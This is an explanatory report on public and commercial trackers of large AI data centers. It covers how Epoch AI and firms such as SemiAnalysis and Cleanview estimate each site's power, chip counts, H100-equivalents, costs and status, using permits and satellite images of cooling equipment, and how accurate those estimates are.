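# Public trackers and databases of frontier AI data centers

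## What data-center trackers record and the units they use

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies now build AI data centers in groups, phase by phase, on a single site called a campus. The largest campuses hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and need as much electricity as a mid-sized city. A data-center tracker is a maintained database that records where each site or building is, who is behind it, how large it is and how much of it is already running.

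### Why trackers exist

No official register lists the world's large AI data centers. The online directory Data Center Map explains in *About our Data* that operators don't have to register their sites in a central database, so every list depends on voluntary submissions or the compiler's own research. Governments are only beginning to collect statistics. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration launched three voluntary pilot surveys of data-center energy use, limited to Texas, Washington state and the Washington, D.C., area.

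The permits that tracker compilers rely on often name an unfamiliar company, because many developers buy land and apply for permits through shell companies. In states such as Delaware and Nevada, a person can form one without disclosing who owns it, according to Quartz (2026). Meta has operated as Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, and Wisconsin Watch found that it used two shell companies to develop a $1 billion project in the small city of Beaver Dam, where officials kept the plan quiet for more than a year. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed over 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with what looked like shell companies. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found such agreements in at least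 25 of 31 Virginia projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Companies say the agreements protect their trade secrets and bargaining position.

Company announcements can also mislead because they tend to give the planned size of a finished campus and do not always include when each stage will open. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) cites these missing dates as a source of confusion about true capacity. In April 2026, for example, about 0.3 gigawatts was running at the US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center programme, and Epoch AI projected that those sites would pass 9 gigawatts by 2029.

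### Who keeps them

Trackers come in several kinds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, runs a research database that anyone can download. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells an industry model, the *Datacenter Industry Model*. Cleanview tracks individual US developments from their first filing. Data Center Map is a directory where operators list their own sites. The environmental group FracTracker Alliance publishes a map for residents and campaigners. *Mapping the Data Center Boom*, an online event by Halt the Harm Network, was about this map.

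### What a record holds

Epoch's record for Stargate Abilene, an eight-building campus in Texas, contains most of the kinds of data that trackers are designed to collect. The table shows its main entries as of 1 November 2026, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Field | Entry for Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|
| Location | Abilene, Texas |
| Chip owner | Oracle |
| User | OpenAI |
| Status | Operational |
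| IT power | 824 MW |
| Computing capacity | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Chips | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion |
| Dates | Land clearing from May 2024; last two buildings running by an estimated 1 November 2026 |
| Main sources | Developer's impact report, air permit application, construction company's project profile |

The chip owner is the company that owns the AI chips at a site, and the user is the company that runs its models on them. Neither has to own the building. At Abilene, a third company, Crusoe, developed the campus. The distinction between owner and user matters most when adding up the computing power of rival AI companies. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, SpaceXAI owns all the chips, but its competitor Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use the whole capacity, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists Anthropic as the only user. The site's computing power is therefore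 correctly counted under SpaceXAI in a total by owner and under Anthropic in a total by user.

A data center's owner and user are the hardest fields to fill. Epoch AI names an owner in 86 of 96 records and a user in only 71, and it labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Cleanview instead records a tenant and a utility, along with location, status and power. A tenant leases the building and may rent out its own chips, so the tenant and the user may be different companies.

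Cost figures also need to be checked for what they include. Epoch's capital cost covers chips and other computing hardware, land, the building shell and electrical equipment. When two of Abilene's buildings were running, Epoch put the cost at $7.8 billion, including $5.4 billion for computing hardware. A developer that quotes only its construction budget will give a far smaller number for the same campus.

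### IT power, facility power and H100e

Trackers usually state a data center's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The figure can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, networking equipment and storage. Facility power also includes the power for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity.

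A hypothetical campus with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 has a facility power of 100 × 1.3 = 130 MW. Newspapers could correctly describe it as either a 100 MW or a 130 MW data center. But if someone mistakes the 130 MW for IT power and multiplies by 1.3 again, they will get a facility power of 169 MW. Any estimate of the number of chips based on that IT power will also be 30% too high.

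Real campuses show the same gap. With two buildings running, Abilene had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. (Three days earlier Epoch AI had 96 sites, with 15.1 GW and 19.6 GW, so a total from this database needs a date beside it.)

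Peak PUE differs from the ordinary PUE that operators publish, which compares average energy use over a period such as a year. The peak figure tends to be higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google's sites when there is no better evidence.

Company documents sometimes use a narrower measure than either IT or facility power. SpaceX's prospectus lists about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2, a newer Memphis campus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power for the servers alone and records 239 MW of IT power, because switches and other equipment between the servers also need electricity. Epoch AI estimates that in a common Nvidia system, each watt that reaches an AI chip requires 1.53 watts at the server, 1.74 watts of IT power and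 2.44 watts for the whole facility. By that estimate, the chips use about 41% of a facility's power at peak.

Trackers also use different terms for power. SemiAnalysis counts "critical IT power". Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* uses "IT capacity" for the servers' share and "power capacity" for the total the campus can draw. A figure in megawatts without such a label cannot safely be compared with others.

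Two sites with the same power capacity can differ in computing capacity, because some chips do more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch believes most of the largest training runs use this number format. One H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second.

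An H100e figure expresses the peak arithmetic speed of a data center's chips as an equivalent number of H100s. Colossus 1 has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer B200s, or 230,000 chips in total, but Epoch rates it at 276,000 H100e because each B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. An H200 counts as one H100 because its peak arithmetic speed is the same, although it has more memory and does some work faster.

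Ranking sites by power and by computing capacity can therefore give different orders. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW compared with 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e compared with 1,019,000). Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips, has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, while New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, has about 790. The H100e figures are usually less certain than the power figures. For most sites, Epoch calculates them from the power estimate and a best guess at the type of chip, so an error in either makes them wrong.

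### Capacity and consumption

All of these megawatt figures are capacities, meaning the most a site could draw. Epoch estimates that the data centers it covers typically consume 60 to 80% of capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The hypothetical campus with 130 MW of facility power would then draw 78 to 104 MW on average, or about 680 to 910 gigawatt-hours a year, compared with about 1,140 at constant full load.

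Even Epoch AI's own summary blurs the distinction between power capacity and actual power use. It describes Colossus 2 as "drawing" 1,246 MW, although that figure is the site's IT power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, however, notes that a facility does not necessarily run at full capacity at all times.

Estimates of energy use depend heavily on the assumed load. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Guidi, Dominici and colleagues collected facility power capacities for 403 large US data centers, which averaged 39.9 MW each. At full capacity, those sites would use about 141 terawatt-hours a year. The researchers tried average loads of 48, 58, 66 and 70% of capacity and got totals of about 68, 82, 93 and 99 terawatt-hours. These loads are below Epoch's range, but the sample includes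 many ordinary cloud data centers, and the percentages are assumed scenarios rather than measurements. Even peak power may be below the rated capacity. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a simulated 10 MW AI data center peaked at about 73% of its rated power.

### What runs now and what may come later

Operating capacity covers the buildings that a tracker's analysts judge to be running today. Full build-out is the capacity a campus should have when every planned building is finished. Abilene's operating capacity rose from 103 MW of IT power in September 2025 to 206 MW that December, 412 MW in May 2026, 618 MW in September and 824 MW in November. Quoting 824 MW in the spring of 2026, before the May increase, would have overstated the campus's operating capacity fourfold. Cleanview lists New Carlisle at 1,101 MW of operating capacity and 2,202 MW at full build-out,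 both in facility power.

The "operating" label is partly a judgment. Oracle had given no date for Abilene's last two buildings, so Epoch compared photographs. Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch estimated that building 3 had needed another seven months from that point, so it added seven months to March and estimated that building 8 would be operating in early November.

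Planned capacity is looser still. It covers whatever a company has announced, proposed or obtained permits for but does not yet operate, so a planned project may have only a press release or may already have land and every permit. Trackers differ on whether to include sites under construction. Cleanview counts them separately, and in November 2026 it listed 1,420 US data-center buildings as operating, 574 as under construction, meaning that work had started on the ground, and 2,613 as planned. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie divides the early stages more finely, from "disclosed" through zoning and land purchase to "permitted".

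### The evidence behind an entry

Satellite images show when crews clear the land, when roofs go on and how much cooling equipment stands outside, which gives a rough indication of how much power the building can use. Data centers normally need air permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. These permits list the generators and their sizes, and Cleanview uses them to find turbine models that press releases leave out. Building permits and similar construction filings give floor plans and expected completion dates. Utility filings can show how much electricity a customer has requested. Securities filings, the documents that companies must give to investors, may state the number of chips and megawatts, as SpaceX's prospectus does. Company statements include social media posts and earnings calls. On a September 2026 call, an Oracle executive said that six of Abilene's eight buildings,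 with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer.

A permit is good evidence of what a developer planned when it applied, but those plans can change. Recent satellite images show what is on the site, but analysts still have to estimate its power capacity in megawatts from the visible cooling fans, and these estimates have a wide margin of error.

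## How Epoch AI builds an entry in its open database

Epoch AI rarely knows how many chips a data center holds. For most sites, its analysts look at the cooling equipment outside, estimate how much heat it can remove, convert that into power for the servers, and work out how many chips the power could run. Epoch's first database of AI hardware instead started from the chips that companies disclosed and calculated the power from them.

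### From GPU Clusters to AI data centers

Epoch AI built that earlier database, GPU Clusters, which covers over 500 groups of AI chips dating from 2019 to 2025. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) According to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), Epoch AI searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", used the language model GPT-4o to pick cluster names out of the articles, and added systems from public lists such as the Top500 supercomputer ranking. It then searched by hand for each cluster's owner, location, start date and chips. It estimated each cluster's power demand by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, by 1.82 to account for other computing equipment, and by PUE.

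This only worked where companies talked about their hardware. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered 43% of Meta's AI computing power, 10% of Amazon Web Services' and none of Apple's. It included less than 4% of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. Overall coverage was 10 to 20%. Each record also described a cluster at a single date, and an expansion of more than 20% required a new record, which was awkward for a campus that opens one building at a time.

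Epoch AI launched the Frontier Data Centers Hub on 4 November 2025 with 13 large US sites. It intended the satellite images and permits as an independent check on capacity and construction progress, whereas GPU Clusters had relied mainly on disclosures and press reports. The hub is now called AI data centers and covers 99 sites. GPU Clusters is still online, and analysts have used it as a source of leads. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists March 2026 as the last update to GPU Clusters.

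Epoch names Chinese sites in its newer database and gives their addresses where it has them. In the older GPU Clusters database, it hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, partly because it feared that publicity would lead owners to remove information.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI gets leads from company announcements, news stories, social media and other trackers. Aterio, a company that sells data on data centers, reported the Goodnight campus in Texas before Epoch had it, and the New York Times first alerted Epoch to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. Analysts also find some sites by accident while looking for others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, they found buildings belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When choosing which sites to add, Epoch favours the largest and leaves out those where construction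 hasn't begun.

A news story may name only the county where a data center is located. Analysts knew that one of the Mississippi sites was somewhere in Madison County, so they scanned satellite images of the area until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched the design of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When a visual search fails, analysts use AI tools to look for documents such as permits, which often give a more precise address.

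From above, a data center can easily pass for a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch's analysts look for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. In China, a building often covers the substation, so they look for the cables coming out of it.

### Judging when a building is running

Analysts use free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to work out when land was cleared and roofs went up. New images are released often, but they are too coarse to show individual fans. To identify and count cooling equipment, analysts buy commercial satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, and they can order a new image of a specific site. They sometimes also use drone video and thermal images.

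A building that looks finished may still be months from running, because technicians have to install and test the servers. Analysts therefore look for signs of activity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the record for a campus in Inner Mongolia, cites water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured smears on the cooling fans. Spinning fans leave these smears in satellite images because the satellite captures each colour at a slightly different moment. At an Alibaba campus in Zhangbei, Hebei province, analysts saw snow in some of the chillers' fan openings in December 2025. They concluded that those chillers were probably off, since warm air would have melted the snow, according to the copy of Epoch's data that Globaia (2026) hosts.

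When images don't show when a building started running, analysts estimate the date from typical construction times. *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's record for a Google campus in Nebraska, lists the first building as running from April 2024 because by then its roof had been finished for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five.

Epoch may revise such estimates when a company statement contradicts them. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked finished in March 2026, though fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. Epoch had expected them to be running by 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, which was only enough for two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the analysts moved the start date for the third and fourth buildings to late May. A start date in the database can therefore be wrong by weeks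 or months even when the building is clearly visible, and each wrong date means that a whole building's capacity is wrongly included in the current total or left out of it.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much power its servers can use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes two common ways to remove the heat. A cooling tower exposes warm water to the outside air and lets some of it evaporate. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, with fans that pull air over its hot coils. Both have to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them.

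Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model for air-cooled chillers predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate model. Useful measurements across the different types include fan diameter and the floor space a unit takes up. Analysts multiply the predicted capacity by the number of units they can count, then apply the formulas below.

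| To estimate | Formula | Values that Epoch AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| IT power from cooling | Capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead | Cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE |
| IT power from chips | Number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead | IT overhead is 1.14 |
| Facility power | IT power × peak PUE | 1.2 for hyperscalers, 1.4 for others |
| Number of chips | IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead) | The two overheads multiply to 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server and for non-Nvidia servers |
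| Computing capacity in H100e | Number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 |
| Capital cost | IT power in GW × $38 billion | $26 billion for computing hardware, $12 billion for construction |

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. Without this step, an analyst would attribute that heat to the servers and overstate the IT power.

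The peak PUE in the table is a default that analysts replace when they have better evidence. Hyperscalers, the companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest cloud-computing networks, tend to have more efficient buildings. For other companies, Epoch AI drew on sources including the Uptime Institute's average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW and SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.35 for a typical leased data center.

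#### Google Omaha

A permit for Google's campus in Omaha provides a check on Epoch AI's cooling model. The methodology shows a photograph of one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute through the towers. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

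The photograph shows seven towers, but the permit covers 14 in two buildings, according to the *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), which Nebraska's environment department (NDEE) drafted for Westwood Solutions LLC. Each tower has two sections, and each section handles 5,160 gallons per minute, for a total of 144,480 gallons per minute across all 14 towers. The seven in the photograph would handle half of that, equivalent to about 106 MW of cooling. Either the 210.5 MW estimate is for both buildings and Epoch's caption is wrong, or the model overestimated one building by a factor of two.

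A mistake in the caption is more likely. Epoch AI's database lists each building at 79 MW of IT power. If a single building had 210.5 MW of cooling, its IT power would be at least 175 MW after dividing by the peak PUE of 1.2. Half of that cooling, about 105 MW, is much closer to the listed 79 MW, although the ratio is 1.33, still above 1.2. Epoch may have used a higher overhead or treated one of the towers as a spare. Cleanview lists the first building at 87 MW.

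The backup generators support the same conclusion. NDEE lists 81 large emergency generators for the two buildings, and their maximum fuel-burning rates add up to about 590 MW of heat. At 35 to 40% efficiency, they could supply roughly 207 to 236 MW of electricity. Two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each and a peak PUE of 1.2 would need 190 MW, so the generators could power the whole site with some capacity to spare, but only about half of a site with twice as much IT power. The cooling model therefore seems to have passed its check at Omaha, but for 14 towers rather than seven.

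Generators alone are weaker evidence of a site's power demand. Developers often install enough to cover peak demand, but sometimes install far fewer, and Epoch AI finds that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. An analyst who relied on the generator total at such a site would underestimate its power demand.

#### Where the cooling model fails

The model can be badly wrong if an analyst mistakes one kind of cooling equipment for another. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW, which the analysts rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size (Epoch now projects about 2.3 GW of IT power for the entire campus once complete). The analysts later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers rather than cooling towers. The same mistake at a smaller building could produce an estimate that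 was wrong by a similar proportion but still looked plausible.

Epoch's cooling model, its most distinctive method, doesn't apply to Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, and one of these buildings can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Analysts have to estimate the buildings' power from other evidence, such as permits or company statements. Epoch expects this building design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

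### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed the type and number of its chips, analysts can reverse the formulas and calculate the IT power from the chips. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than estimating power by counting fans. Usually, though, analysts have only the power estimate and must infer the chips from it.

To infer which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI draws on Chip Owners, another of its datasets, which estimates how many chips of each type the big companies hold over time. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026 uses a mix of two TPU generations, the v6e and the v7.

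Assumptions about chips can affect a site's estimated computing capacity more than the power estimate does. Epoch AI's Omaha record covers five buildings, three operating and two expected, each with 79 MW of IT power. It credits the building that opened in April 2024 with 40,000 H100e, the one that opened in June 2026 with 110,000, and the one expected in July 2028 with 402,000. The growth comes entirely from the assumption that later buildings will hold newer chips. Two buildings with the same power can therefore differ tenfold in the database without direct evidence of which chips either one holds.

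The method also depends on identifying the chip owner correctly, because the owner determines which purchases the analysts look at. In October 2026, Epoch added Meta as the speculative owner of the chips at QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa. In the same update, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the site's projected computing capacity fell from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e when the analysts replaced some of the expected Rubin chips with older B300s.

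The two datasets draw on each other, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. In Chip Owners, Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI uses only the parts of Chip Owners that have independent sources, so that it doesn't infer a data center's chips from an estimate that already includes that data center.

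A building's power capacity also doesn't show how full the building is. For Horinger, Epoch AI had a report that about 76% of the area's server racks were occupied, so it multiplied each building's capacity by that share. Most sites have no published occupancy figure.

#### Converting chips to H100e

Nvidia usually quotes its chips' speed "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the headline figure. Epoch AI halves the quoted speed because it believes that most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. For the H100, this gives the 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the table. Anyone who repeats the H100e calculation for another chip without halving a speed quoted with sparsity will double the estimate of a site's computing capacity.

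Nvidia's product names are also confusing. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, while a GB200 NVL72 is a whole server containing 72 B200s. When a company announces 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 B200s, not 50,000 servers with 3.6 million GPUs.

### Stargate Abilene, step by step

Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, announced that each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" (Crusoe, 2025). Epoch's data has 50,400 GPUs per building, which would fill exactly 700 of the 72-GPU servers.

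The eight buildings therefore hold 8 × 50,400 = 403,200 chips. Of these, 100,800 are B200s in the first two buildings, and 302,400 are newer B300s in the other six. Globaia's copy of the data from September 2026 has the same split, and Epoch AI's change log shows the B300s reaching 302,400 on 1 November. The data credits both types with 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The rest is arithmetic:

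- 403,200 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 2.016 × 10²¹ operations a second
- 2.016 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = 1,018,696 H100e

The total is given to seven digits, which is more precision than the evidence supports. Crusoe's round figure of "up to" 50,000 chips per building would give a total of at most about 1,010,600 H100e. The split between B200s and B300s doesn't affect the total, because the two count equally. Epoch AI inferred that the later buildings hold B300s partly because their chillers are slightly larger than those on the earlier buildings of the same design. It took this as a sign of slightly more power per server, but its record lists the same 103 MW of IT power for all eight buildings.

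Epoch AI had six sources for power, some of them direct reports of capacity and others its own estimates from cooling equipment and chips. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. It is well below the midpoint of the range but matches the chip calculation. At 1,200 watts each, 50,400 chips multiplied by the overhead of 1.74 need 105 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 brings that to 147 MW. The six sources may not be fully independent, since Crusoe's 2024 impact report supplied information on both the power capacity and the number of chips.

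In September 2026, Oracle said that six buildings had 618 MW, which works out to 103 MW of IT power each, about 2% below Epoch's figure at the time. Epoch then lowered its projection for the whole campus from 843 to 824 MW. Its records now imply about 144 MW of facility power per building, so the 147 MW in the methodology is slightly out of date.

Without these cross-checks, a reader could easily misinterpret Crusoe's own announcements. The company gave "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight, or about 100 MW and 150 MW per building, respectively. The figures are consistent if the first is IT power and the second is facility power.

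### Capital cost

Epoch AI calculates every site's capital cost by multiplying its IT power by the same rate, $38 billion per gigawatt (the rate was $44 billion at launch). For Abilene, 0.824 GW × $38 billion gives $31.3 billion, but the record lists $31.2 billion because the unrounded rate is slightly lower. Google Omaha, with 237 MW, comes to $9.0 billion.

Epoch applies the same cost per megawatt to every site, whatever chips it uses and whenever it opened. It justifies this by saying that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time, and that computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost. But it acknowledges that real costs vary significantly with the exact hardware, the discount a buyer negotiates, local wages and tax breaks. For example, Google designs its own chips and Oracle buys Nvidia's, yet the database assigns both the same cost per megawatt. The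 cost column therefore adds no information about a site beyond its power capacity, and a researcher can't use it to tell which company builds more cheaply.

Epoch AI has also published a more detailed cost model for a typical 1 GW data center that a US hyperscaler owns and operates. It takes server and network costs from public SemiAnalysis estimates and building costs from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. It assumes that every server is an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, so it too is of little use for estimating the cost of a campus full of Google's or Amazon's chips.

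### How the database stores its estimates

Epoch AI keeps its results in three linked tables. The counts below are from when the database had 96 sites.

| Table | Rows | What each row holds |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 96 | One site, with its location, chip owner, users, current capacity and cost, main sources and a link to the calculations |
| Timelines | 576 | One site on one date, with a note on construction, the number of buildings running, IT and facility power, H100e and costs |
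| Chip quantities | 248 | One type of chip at one site from a given date, with the number of chips, their owner and user, and how Epoch determined the type and number |

The Timelines table has an average of six rows per site, and some of the dates are in the future, such as Omaha's, which run to July 2028. Adding up the last row for each site therefore gives a forecast of total capacity, not the capacity running today. The "current" fields in the Data centers table avoid this problem.

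In the Chip quantities table, a number applies until a later row for the same site and chip type replaces it. Two columns show whether the type and the number came from a company disclosure or an estimate. These columns are among the most useful in the database for judging a record, because they separate sites with known hardware from those where Epoch inferred the chips from power and purchases. Even Abilene's B300s are labeled "Estimate" in both columns.

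Some other fields are mostly empty. Only 15% of the Timelines rows include an estimate of water use, and only 10% of the site records list investors.

#### Confidence labels

Epoch names a chip owner for 90% of sites and a user for 74%, but it labels some of these names "speculative", so the share with a well-established user is below 74%. At Omaha, for example, Epoch is confident that Google owns the chips but lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as only a speculative user. Users are harder to identify because AI companies often keep secret which rented data center they are using, or how much of it.

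Epoch AI's confidence labels apply to the names of owners, users and wider projects such as Stargate, but not to figures for power, computing capacity or cost. In the Omaha record, for example, the "confident" label beside Google's name doesn't cover the 237 MW figure.

#### Calculation sheets

Every record links to a spreadsheet with the site's timeline, chip numbers, cooling equipment counts and the calculations. Outsiders can see which evidence an estimate uses and change an assumption. For example, someone who thinks a site has older chips than Epoch assumes can replace the chip type and recalculate the H100e without repeating the satellite work.

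### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI states that its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site listed at 100 MW, this means an 80% chance that the real capacity is between about 71 and 140 MW. If the claim is right, roughly 20 of the 99 sites have larger errors.

The published evidence for the cooling model is encouraging but limited. In two cases, Epoch obtained a site's actual cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In others, it compared the model's predictions with another reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of that value. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could be much larger, because the same equipment can provide from half to twice the cooling that the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Epoch has not seen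 errors that large in practice.

However, Epoch explains in a footnote that the largest error was originally higher and that, after seeing some of these results, it tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. The range of 77% to 118% therefore measures how well the model fits cases that helped to shape it, and the model could be less accurate at new sites. A stronger test would be to set some sites aside before tuning, or to publish estimates for new sites and compare them with later disclosures.

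The reference cases have two other weaknesses. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, because converting a chip count into megawatts requires assumptions about overheads. The cases also come from sites where Epoch had useful information from a company or a permit. Epoch depends most on the cooling model at sites without such information, where there is no direct check on the model's accuracy. Even the close match with Oracle at Abilene is weak evidence of the model's accuracy at those sites, since Epoch already had a chip count from the developer.

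The factor of 1.4 is somewhat wider than the range in the reference checks, which suggests Epoch has allowed for some of this extra uncertainty. It is a reasonable working margin for a single site, but the evidence isn't strong enough to treat it as a tested error rate.

The margin of error is wide enough to affect rankings. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, a ratio of 1.2. If both figures came from cooling estimates alone, the true order could easily be reversed. Omaha, at 237 MW, is too small for any likely error to put it ahead of either. In a total for many sites, independent errors partly cancel, but an error in a shared assumption, such as the cooling overhead, would push many estimates in the same direction.

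## How the paid trackers build theirs

Epoch AI publishes the spreadsheets behind its figures, so anyone can check them. SemiAnalysis, Cleanview, Aterio and SynMax sell their data and publish mostly outlines of their methods, sample records and accounts of individual sites. Readers can tell from this material what evidence each company relies on and where its data is likely to be wrong, but they can rarely check a particular number.

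### Setting sites against chip shipments

The SemiAnalysis *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with historical data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. SemiAnalysis advertised over 4,000 facilities in 2024 and over 5,000 in August 2026. The total includes many ordinary data centers, such as cloud companies' own buildings and colocation sites, where a landlord rents out space and power.

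SemiAnalysis follows each facility through five stages and uses different evidence for each.

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | Property records, zoning changes and permits |
| Ground broken | Frequent satellite images, which software scans for grading, foundations and steel |
| Shell and fit-out | Roofs, generator yards and cooling equipment, measured in satellite images to estimate design capacity |
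| Energized | Substations, transformers, utility filings and power data from public-records requests |
| Live IT load | Chip deployments, checked against estimated shipments |

The third stage resembles Epoch's method of estimating power from cooling equipment. However, SemiAnalysis gives no formulas or margin of error for its version, so outsiders can't compare the two.

SemiAnalysis described its methods more fully in June 2026, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). According to the article, the company's software agents monitor thousands of local government and utility websites, some of which still publish scanned or handwritten documents. SemiAnalysis trained its image-recognition model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. Its staff also order photographs of particular sites on particular days, follow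 the social media pages of construction firms and local opponents, visit sites, and ask regulators for documents that exist only on paper. SemiAnalysis says the full method is not public.

Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, shows how trackers can find permit and pipeline problems that satellite images can't reveal. The campus depended on two on-site gas plants. Their permit applications proposed limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250 tons at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution, but state officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells. These still needed a new gas pipeline, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of it. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. That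 date is unconfirmed, and Oracle told investors in June that it expected delivery in the first half of 2027.

SemiAnalysis also divides capacity by customer, and it splits the megawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic use in each building between training models and inference (running finished models for users). The split between training and inference is probably the hardest part of the product to check, because permits and photographs don't show what a server is computing, and a company can move chips from one task to the other. SemiAnalysis doesn't publicly explain how it makes the split.

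#### How the comparison works

SemiAnalysis checks its site records by comparing the power a company's sites can supply with the power its chips will need. It describes the steps but not the arithmetic. The example below uses an invented company and Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip.

1. **Estimate the chips.** A companion product, SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, forecasts shipments by company, product and quarter, and models more than 60 buyers. Suppose that the invented company will receive 300,000 chips rated at 1,200 watts each.
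2. **Convert them to power.** With Epoch's overhead of 1.74 for the server and network, each chip needs 2,088 watts of IT power, or 626 MW for all 300,000.
3. **Add the installed base.** If the company's existing chips need 400 MW, it will need 1,026 MW altogether.
4. **Add up the sites.** Suppose that the buildings it owns or leases will have 900 MW of IT power by the same date.
5. **Compare the totals.** The company is 126 MW short.

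The shortage may be real, in which case some chips will sit in storage until a building opens. But the analysts may have missed a site or a lease, or overestimated the number of chips. If each new chip needed 20% less power than they assumed, the gap would almost disappear.

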